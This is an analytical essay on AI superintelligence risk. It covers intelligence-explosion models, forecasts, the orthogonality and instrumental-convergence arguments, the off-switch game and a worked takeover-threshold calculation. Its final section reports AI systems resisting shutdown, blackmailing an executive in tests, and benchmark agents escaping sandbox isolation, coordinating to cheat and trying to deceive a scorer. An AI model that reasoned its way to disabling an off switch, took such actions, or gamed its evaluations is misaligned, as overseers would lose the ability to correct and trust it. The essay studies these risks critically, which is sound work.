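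*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a research operation made up of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, in which each round of improvements makes the next easier. The process does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. AI laboratories already have something like this operation, with people in charge.

The companies' own figures show how much of their work AI now does, though each has a weakness. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code measure volume, not quality. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers, and Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for the models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research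 computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that the company finds them worth running, but not how much they discover.

METR's November study is better evidence, because outsiders with access to internal data made the estimate. They were confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. They attributed roughly 80% of it to AI use, but considered this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae. Researchers at Anthropic mostly use the models as assistants. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

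Outsiders cannot check this properly. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and McCandlish defended the cuts by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from the laboratories, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though they give it free use of their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial reason to welcome a report of rapid progress.

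Christiano also argues from mathematics. He told his Toronto audience that AI had advanced the subject more in October than the whole previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power for its experiments, but also gets far more money and attention. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because a computer can often check a formal proof in minutes, while finding out whether a new training method works at full scale may require months of training a model with it.

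### A simple model of the intelligence explosion

How much this difference matters depends on how AI research responds to better AI. A small model makes the question precise. Let A be the level of AI software, and let R be all the research that anyone has put into it so far. Suppose that A grows as R to the power r, so that r is the number of times A doubles whenever R doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research and that its pace is proportional to A:

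A = R^r, and R grows at a rate proportional to A.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the AI doing that research is now twice as fast. Dividing one by the other, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, everything depends on r:

| r | Length of successive doublings, in months | Time until A is 64 times its starting level |
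|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 6 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192, 384 | 63 years |

With r = 2, an endless series of doublings would take only about 41 months, at which point A would be infinite. A can't actually become infinite, so r would have to fall before then, as the software approached the limits set by physics and mathematics. In the model, most of the change comes late. The first 64-fold improvement takes three years, and all later improvement takes about five more months.

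The model assumes that software twice as good does research twice as fast, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose, with a fixed stock of chips, doubling A multiplies the pace of research by only 2^s, where s is less than 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the last, and progress speeds up only if r times s is more than 1. With r = 2 and s = 0.5, the series goes back to 12, 12, 12 and there is no explosion.

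Slow experiments, by contrast, set a minimum time for each step. If nobody can confirm a doubling without a three-month training run, the r = 2 series becomes 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3, 3, 3 months. Running more copies of the AI doesn't shorten the training run. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an Epoch AI report by the economist Phil Trammell. According to its title, such limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research. Growth would then be only exponential, but a doubling every three months still multiplies A by 16 each year, which would be little comfort to people trying to regulate the technology.

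Even if r is below 1, replacing human researchers with much faster AI could bring a large one-off gain before progress slowed. The blog post *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* reports a calculation with r at 0.7 in which the first year after full automation brings 3.5 years' worth of progress with no additional chips. In the simple model, each doubling after that would take about a third longer than the one before. But laboratories keep adding chips and people. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that progress can accelerate even while each improvement takes more work, as long as the amount of work done grows faster.

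### Why the loop may not sustain itself

I. J. Good thought that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and eight other economists show that it might not. They ask when acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing.

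Their calculation follows one pass through the loop. Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year in recent years, so they assume that tripling research effort triples efficiency. By their estimate, tripling efficiency raises capability by about seven points on the ECI. The loop therefore sustains itself only if those seven points are enough to triple research effort again, which works out at about 15% more research effort per point.

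Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has actually raised engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. To reach 15%, the gain would have had to be more than ninefold. They also think fourfold is very likely too high, so on their figures the loop was not self-sustaining over that period.

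The result is less reassuring than it sounds because it is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the value of a point is rising. In the October polls that METR saw, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. If that doubling were real, and the newer model scored four points or fewer above Mythos 5, the productivity gain between the two models would already exceed 15% a point. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered them casually and one person's speed isn't the company's. But the example shows that it would take little to reverse the conclusion.

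Several things could also stop an acceleration after it had begun. AI may speed up only part of the work. If training a model has two steps of equal cost and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves, and further progress depends on improving the other step. High-quality data could run short. Political opposition could be another obstacle. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects because of local opposition.

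Some writers consider such obstacles decisive. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to its own development but that progress will look "more linear than exponential", because adding agents and chips brings more waste and repetition. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the bottlenecks "structural, not incidental". METR looked for bottlenecks inside Anthropic and found no sign of any that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this finding, and Zvi complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

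Both sides can explain the doubled pace at Anthropic, because a one-off gain from good coding assistants and the beginning of an intelligence explosion would look much the same after a single year. Anthropic's supply of chips also kept growing over the same period, so the acceleration METR measured is not evidence of what would happen if that growth stopped.

### The case that current methods will not get there

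Newport thinks that superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is "many, many key technical innovations away" and that making large language models bigger won't supply them. In his view, the laboratories avoid this problem by saying that their models will find the missing innovations themselves, which he calls a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. Yann LeCun also thinks large language models won't reach human-level intelligence, though he expects other designs to do so eventually.

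One of Newport's readers replied by citing ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. Early in 2026 the best models scored below 2%. The reader wrote that AI had completely solved it by September, which slightly overstates the result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with memory-management software that OpenAI had designed, but 62.7% in the standard set-up that allows a fair comparison with other models. Even the lower score is a large improvement in a few months. It is evidence against the view that language models had stopped improving at unfamiliar problems, though it doesn't show that they can invent a new kind of AI.

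Cunningham and colleagues offer a version of Newport's argument that is harder to answer. They distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making an algorithm run faster, from the broad ones that most work requires. AI could accelerate its own progress at narrow tasks, because a computer can check the results, while improving slowly at judgement or at learning in a new setting. The curves would then rise steeply without superintelligence getting much closer. But a narrow system searching for higher scores might find a much better way of learning that would improve everything else. Newport is right that nobody has shown this will happen, but he is too quick to call self-improvement a trope now that METR has measured a modest form of it.

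Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks that language models won't lead to superintelligence, but he is still worried because he expects something else to. He argues that the human cortex runs roughly one learning algorithm, simple enough for our genes to encode, and that this same design let people invent both farming and space rockets. Somebody may therefore find a similar algorithm and go from an unimpressive program to superintelligence with little warning. He guesses that it might run on a single gaming graphics card, in which case we couldn't judge how close it was from the size of the laboratories' data centres.

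Critics reply that neuroscientists have looked for the brain's method for decades, and that if language models fail, there is no particular reason to expect a replacement within ten years. Others think falling chip prices are a reason to expect one. By one rough estimate from 2025, training a system with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime costs about $200,000, so a small research group can afford to try. Byrnes' view is speculative, but it shows that the failure of today's methods would not by itself refute the camp's first claim.

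### Forecasts and what they forecast

Most published forecasts are about milestones on the way to superintelligence, and the milestones differ. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, August 2025) divides the debate into "sprinters", who think AGI is imminent, "marathoners", who expect AI to spread gradually, industry by industry, and sceptics. The table lists the marathoners and sceptics alongside individual forecasts.

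| Who | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zvi | Full recursive self-improvement | Perhaps under a year from November 2026, on a simple extrapolation | Zvi |
| Jack Clark | AI that can develop its own successor | Within two years of May 2026, possibly sooner | Clark |
| Paul Christiano | Billions of AI systems better than the best humans at everything | Possible within four years of November 2026 | BetaKit |
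| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Marathoners | AGI | Not by 2030, possibly never | Webster |
| Sceptics | AGI | Decades away, if ever | Webster |

Zvi and Clark forecast the automation of AI research rather than superintelligence. If r is well below 1, a laboratory could automate its research in 2027 and still be a long way from a machine that far surpasses people. Christiano's milestone is the closest to superintelligence, but he describes what could happen if the pace since 2018 continues, and gives no probability for it. He does give a probability for sustained acceleration in AI progress. Infobae reports that he raised that estimate from 50% to about two thirds in two months, based on data he has little confidence in.

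In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander separates the steps with unusual care. He gives even odds that AI smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will follow within four years of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and even odds of ten years for a system that could fit a century of technological progress into one year. In the scenario he considers most likely, the first milestone comes in 2031 and the last in the late 2030s, with offices still adopting the earlier systems in between. He could therefore agree about the date of AGI with someone who expects superintelligence to follow quickly, but differ by a decade about when superintelligence will arrive.

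*the ai explosion might never happen* summarises an older estimate by the researcher Tom Davidson, which gives a similar length for the approach to AGI. In his model, AI takes a median of 2.9 years to go from being able to do 20% of mental tasks to being able to do all of them, with an 80% range from under a year to more than twelve.

Some of the cautious forecasts now look too cautious. In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters about the chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple in speed by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20% and the forecasters' was 8%. Fifteen months later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. That estimate is of a different quantity and covers only one company, so the forecasts may still turn out right. But the change may already be well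 under way, with more than three years of the forecast period left.

Alexander calls recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his forecast. He doesn't know what happens to progress when there is far more research talent than computing power to test its ideas, and he doubts that anyone else does. Data from the laboratories could help answer this. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI models for research, and they suggest a trial to measure how much more researchers get done with each better model. Until somebody publishes such figures, what outsiders know can fit a forecast of either two years or twenty.

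## Why a superintelligence might act against people

The camp's second claim is that a superintelligence would probably act on goals that are not ours. This needs a separate argument, because a superintelligence could arrive and be harmless. One of the most careful versions comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lays it out in six steps before attacking it. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. Aligned agents, in his argument, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look good enough to use. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, the problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power, and that loss will be a catastrophe.

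Each of Carlsmith's six steps assumes that the earlier ones hold, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives every step 80% should give the conclusion only about 26%. Nate Soares objects that this makes disaster look like a chain of unlikely events, when he thinks a good outcome requires many things to go right. Much of the dispute concerns four premises about motives: advanced AI will be an agent, training may give it goals nobody intended, intelligence won't correct those goals, and staying running and gaining resources are useful for almost any goal.

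### Whether advanced AI will be an agent

Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is concerned with systems that have what he calls strategic awareness. Such a system can work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. Chess programs lack this awareness. They have been better than every human for about two decades, but none has resisted being shut down, and they plan only about chess, with no model of the computer they run on.

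Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, grants that a very capable AI might not have to be an agent. He expects people to build agents anyway, because a system that can carry out complex plans by itself can replace paid workers. A language model on its own is barely an agent, but it becomes one inside software that takes an objective, has the model draft a plan, carries out the steps and revises the plan when something fails.

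A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that trained systems will pursue coherent long-term goals. A coding agent that works for six hours and stops when the program runs doesn't need any goals beyond that task. This matters because Bostrom's argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an AI would try to preserve itself starts with an agent whose goal extends some way into the future.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, thought that competition and self-improvement would make AI systems more coherent. His example of an incoherent agent, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, and a rival could take its money on every leg. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them, until it behaved like the perfectly rational agent of economics. Bostrom is less sure,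 because an agent loses little by having inconsistent beliefs if it never meets a bookmaker who can exploit them, and removing them takes effort. Tarsney also doubts that AI systems will become perfectly rational, although he assumes perfect rationality in his own proofs.

A better reason to expect long-term goals is that customers will pay for them. A company that wants an AI to run a year-long project needs it to keep to the aim and recover from setbacks. For that year, the system has to behave as if it had a lasting goal, which is enough for most of the arguments below. But it doesn't follow that the goal would last beyond the project, or that a thousand copies working on different projects would share any purpose.

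### How training can produce the wrong goals

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some behaviour rather than writing its goals in directly, and training strengthens whatever internal processes produced that behaviour. Sometimes they reward the wrong thing. In one case that Thorstad cites, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing as few tomatoes in need of water as possible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, they wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, but it learned to stand the red brick on end.

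Even a correct reward can produce the wrong goal if pursuing another goal would also earn it. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value collecting the keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. The general difficulty, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, is that trainers reward a system for what it does, mostly without knowing why it does it.

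Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their book's case on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured only traits that helped pass on genes, yet it produced people who like sweet food and sex, and who then invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to stray as far from its makers' intentions, in ways nobody could foresee from its behaviour in training. The comparison shows that this can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it would. Developers can to some extent inspect a system's goals, test it in unusual situations and start again when the results look bad, none of which was possible in evolution.

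Thorstad objects that the standard examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He tested a scenario from Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o that goal and suggested giving people tumours, it refused and explained why doing so would be wrong.

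GPT-4o's reply is a good answer to the old fear that a machine would take its instructions too literally, but a poor one to the camp's present fear that a system could understand human morality and still have bad goals. Such a system would give the same reply, so the reply doesn't show whether a system's goals are good. Rendall and colleagues add that current systems sometimes knowingly break rules to get a reward.

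Thorstad's other objection, which is harder to meet, is that some misalignment is almost certain but most of it wouldn't matter. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that concern. Thorstad says no known case of misalignment comes close to this. The camp can reply that the system that overvalues green tea is harmless only because its other values are sound. If training left out concern for human freedom, or instilled a version that held only in familiar situations, the error might go unnoticed until the system had the power to act on it. That possibility is a reason to worry, but it doesn't show that training is likely to go so badly wrong.

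Language models learn from human writing, and some people are reassured because they think the models pick up human values in the process. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that a digital mind made by copying a human brain might inherit the person's motives, though the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. A language model is less like a person than such a copy would be. It learns to predict what people write, including liars and tyrants, so it has to be able to imitate them as well as kind people. Developers then train it to play a helpful character, and train it again to finish difficult tasks, which may work against the earlier training. Still, human data puts developers in a much better position than Bostrom expected, because a model that already represents kindness in detail is easier to train to be kind. He had thought it would be easier to build an AI that counted grains of sand than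 one with human-like values.

In the discussion of another Carlsmith essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, one contributor pointed out that developers will explicitly train AI to care about the law, ordinary ethics and human commands, and called the success of such training "a notably open empirical question". Another replied that the usual worry is whether the training will work the first time an AI is both motivated to take over and likely to succeed, rather than whether it can work at all. If it fails then, developers may not get a second attempt.

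### Why intelligence does not guarantee good goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, a superintelligence could use all of that skill to calculate the digits of pi, and it would not necessarily come to see harming people as wrong.

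Bostrom draws support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anybody to act without some desire. But the thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still be brilliant at planning. In the same way, a machine could lack whatever faculty lets people grasp moral truths and still be better than anyone at chemistry or strategy.

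Rendall and colleagues report the opposing suggestion that a superintelligence might adopt the values we would hold if we were impartial and ideally rational. For this to happen, very intelligent minds would have to converge on the same moral views, which philosophers dispute, and then act on those views. The suggestion could be right, but relying on it would be reckless.

The orthogonality thesis claims less than some of its users imply. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals *can* exist. Bostrom also presents his version as a claim about what is possible, not about what engineers will find easy to build. Neither version implies that a harmful goal is likely. Developers don't pick goals at random from all possible goals, and Tarsney accepts that real systems may predictably have values that steer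 them away from seeking power. The thesis undercuts the hope that intelligence alone would make a system good, but the camp needs evidence about training to estimate how likely harmful goals are.

### Why most goals favour staying on

In the best-known statement of instrumental convergence, Omohundro (2008) warned that, unless designed very carefully, a chess robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. The logic is the same as for the strawberry-picking robot in Sullivan's essay. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this logic, yet people in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, and shouted objections.

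Bostrom lists five things that would help with a very wide range of goals: survival, keeping the same goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, or one whose goal is to be off and so would not resist being switched off. But even an agent with a modest goal could have a use for more resources. If it had to make exactly 32 paperclips, it could use them to check the count repeatedly, and would have no reason to stop unless checking had some downside for it.

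Yann LeCun has long argued that machines will have no drive to survive or dominate unless people build one in, because humans got theirs from evolution. The camp disagrees because an agent that values only finishing its task can still have a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Suppose an agent values finishing a task at 100 and not finishing it at 0, and faces a 30% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.7 × 100 = 70. If it loses 5 by disabling the switch, its expected value is 95. Disabling the switch is the better choice whenever the loss is less than 30, even though the agent places no value on its own survival.

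LeCun is therefore wrong that designers must add a drive to survive, but he can fairly answer that they also choose what else the agent values. If they made it count disabling the switch as a loss of 40, it would expect only 60 from doing so and would leave the switch alone. But it is hard to make the penalty cover everything that has the same effect. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro suggested that an AI with a built-in revulsion at changing its own code might build another program to do the forbidden work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) raises a similar problem for training. Seeking power often leads to results that trainers reward, so if they punish it whenever they notice it, a system may learn to seek power discreetly. In 2016 Omohundro wrote that he had seen no evidence that giving AI suitable goals was extremely hard, though he warned that simple proposals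 tend to bring the same behaviour back in a more complicated form.

### The off-switch game

A more promising idea is to make the agent unsure of what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Stuart Russell, studies a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the plan and wait for the human to decide whether to press the switch.

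Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 100 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −50. If the robot acts at once, it expects 60 − 20 = 40. If it waits, and the human always judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so the robot expects 60. Waiting is worth 20 more because the human knows something that the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that a robot that thinks its plan could be either good or bad for a fully rational human always does better by leaving the switch alone.

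The result weakens when people make mistakes. If the human in this example chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 60 − 80*e*. That falls to 40 when *e* is 25%, so the robot should ignore a human who is wrong more than one time in four. We would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and we would not want the toddler to be able to switch the car off. But a superintelligence might reasonably think that most adults are not much better than toddlers at judging its plans.

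A robot that is certain of its plan's value has no incentive to defer to a human. If it is sure the plan is worth 100, waiting for a perfect human gains it nothing, and waiting for one who wrongly presses the switch 30% of the time lowers the expected value to 70. It then has the same incentive as the agent in the first calculation, even though its intentions are good. A robot that keeps learning what people want may become less willing to defer as its uncertainty shrinks.

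Later work has made the model more general, but the robot may still disable its off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference, which the robot uses to estimate what the human values. When the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those values, and even that may not be enough.

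The larger limitation is that the robot's only aim in the off-switch game is to benefit the human, so the designers have solved much of the alignment problem before the game begins. An agent that wanted to calculate digits of pi could be very unsure what people want, but it would have no reason to care. The game is useful to people who can choose an AI's goals, but it doesn't protect them if training produces a different goal from the one they chose.

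### From useful power to total power

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that writers on AI often treat as one: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will therefore pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He illustrates the difference with money, which he accepts would help him with many of his goals. He wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

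Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. The best-known theorem, by former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner and colleagues, shows that for most ways of assigning rewards, it is better to keep more options open. In a simple case, suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose one of 99 activities, and we assign 100 different rewards to these outcomes at random. Shutting down gets the highest reward only one time in 100, so an agent seeking the highest reward will stay on the other 99 times.

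In reply, Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of states in which the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If there are enough of these states, the same theorem implies that most agents will choose Dreamland. If supporters of the theorem accept this, they have found an easy way to make AI safe. They could instead say that any sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, but that would mean the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent would do. The second answer is surely right, so we can learn little from the theorem about systems whose goals come from training rather than from a random draw.

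Tarsney finds more truth in the idea, but also a limit. An agent might face four possible outcomes and a choice between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the first. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a chance of a half rather than a third. Neither position is simply more powerful, so someone who doesn't know the agent's goals can't predict its choice.

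The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for a rational agent, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about an AI with a good chance of total control, and relatively little about one in a world of many rivals where nobody can hope for it. His proofs don't cover agents that dislike seeking power. Thorstad says he is such an agent, and developers are trying to build AIs that are too.

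### The takeover threshold

Whether an agent would try to take over also depends on its chance of success. Suppose it values obeying at 60, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth 100*p* on average, which is more than 60 only when *p* is above 60%. In general, the threshold is the value of obeying minus the value of failure, divided by the value of success minus the value of failure. The threshold rises if the agent values obeying more, and falls if it values success more or minds failure less.

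| Case | Obeying | Success | Failure | Rebels if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 60 | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Obeying satisfies more of its goals | 90 | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Failure is much worse for it | 60 | 100 | −100 | 80% |
| An obedient agent faces a 30% chance of shutdown | 42 | 100 | 0 | 42% |
| It cares what a takeover would do to people | 60 | 50 | 0 | Never |

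The last case, Thorstad's reluctant bank robber, is the only one in which the agent is safe however powerful it becomes. In the fourth case, people who threaten to switch off an obedient agent give it less reason to obey. Rendall and colleagues compare this to a security dilemma between states, in which each side fears the other and both may have an incentive to strike first, even though both would prefer to cooperate.

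The table also shows why the camp gives little weight to good behaviour, even over years, in systems too weak to rebel successfully. The agent in the starting example obeys when its chance of success is 1% or 59% but rebels at 61%, though its goals have not changed. Bostrom warned in 2012 that an agent that cooperated only because cooperation served its goals would turn on people as soon as destroying them served those goals better.

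### Whether the argument can be refuted

Critics complain that the camp's view is hard to refute, because its supporters can take an AI's misbehavior as confirmation of the danger and discount good behavior by saying that the AI may be waiting for a better opportunity.

The complaint is partly fair, but good behaviour is evidence of alignment only to the extent that a misaligned system would be less likely to show it. Suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to be aligned or to be one that would take over if it could. If both kinds would behave well in ordinary use, seeing the system do so should leave the probability that it is misaligned at 50%. Then suppose the system believes it has a real chance to escape control, and that a misaligned system would take that chance half the time. If the system doesn't take it, the probability that it is misaligned should fall to 33%, and after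 three such tests, if they are independent, to 11%. Someone who was not at all reassured by such results would be holding the view as dogma.

Such a test is difficult to run because the system must believe that the opportunity is real. Rendall and colleagues note that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. A model that recognises the test will behave well whatever its goals are.

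Weak systems can still provide some evidence against the camp's view. The threshold calculation assumes that the agent judges its chances well and hides its intentions perfectly, and early systems should often fail at both. If misaligned goals were common, we would expect some of these systems to act against people even with no realistic chance of success, or to reveal their intentions by accident. A long series of systems that could plan but lied badly, and that never resisted correction, would be a reason to think that training works better than the camp fears. Bad behaviour is also ambiguous evidence about a system's goals. A model that cheats on a test may be seeking power, or it may only have learned that cheating gets rewarded. Camp members who treat every such case as the start of a rebellion are inferring goals from behaviour alone, which they warn others not to do.

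The most direct test of a system's goals would be to look inside it, because the result would not depend on how the system behaved or whether it knew anyone was watching. Researchers have made progress with this, but Thorstad, who doubts most of the camp's argument, agrees that even today's systems remain difficult to interpret.

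## What AI systems have done so far

Nobody can yet reliably determine an AI system's goals by inspecting its internals, so the camp argues from how AI systems behave. Until the summer of 2026, its evidence came mostly from laboratory tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Since then, AI agents have broken into real organisations without being told to. Nearly every case can be read either as early misalignment, in which the system pursued something its makers didn't intend, or as the predictable result of people giving it a contrived prompt, an impossible task or weak containment.

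### Laboratory tests

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Its paper *Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025) reports that several leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. Some did so even when told to leave the mechanism alone, and under certain prompts a model did so in up to 97% of runs.

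Instrumental convergence predicts this resistance to shutdown, since nobody had told the models to value their own survival. But the models had also been told to finish the problems, and they may have guessed wrong about which instruction mattered more. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by stating clearly that shutdown took priority, and the models they tried stopped resisting. That explanation fits less well with Palisade's finding that models obeyed the order to allow shutdown less often when it came in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to outrank a user's requests.

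For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that an executive called Kyle will shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. One Claude model wrote in its reasoning that blackmail was highly unethical, but chose to do it because the model was minutes from destruction. In a more extreme scenario, where an executive lies dying in a server room, most of the models were willing to cancel the alert that would bring help.

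Anthropic had written these scenarios so that harm was nearly the only way for the model to avoid being replaced, and it knew of no such case in ordinary use. It also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. The model used blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was a test. We would expect the opposite if the model had only been playing the role the scenario suggested, as a critic could fairly argue. These results also make good behaviour in tests harder to trust.

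Developers have since replaced all these models. The percentages come from particular prompts and don't measure how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to dismiss as staged, because nobody scripted it. OpenAI's agents carried it out, and the company published a long technical report and a plainer summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be misaligned. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

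OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. Under the instructions, retrieving the flag any other way counted as failure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. To measure the agents' full ability, the company switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and never intended to release. Nearly all the others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

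Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible discovered that it could leave messages in a software store shared by all the sandboxes. It asked for help, and other agents found the note and replied. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. Greenblatt reports in a short summary that the agents took under four hours to develop a cheat that worked on every task, by calculating the flags instead of capturing them.

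The agents could have submitted those flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's scorer didn't read their transcripts, the logs of everything they did. But they had read the paper that describes the benchmark, and it led them to think that the scorer would check the transcripts and reject any flag they had got by cheating. Hundreds of agents spent the next few days trying to deceive it.

One agent with a large computing budget became the main organiser and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some experiments were likely to ruin the chances of whichever agent ran them, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. In one case the agent in charge told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer went ahead.

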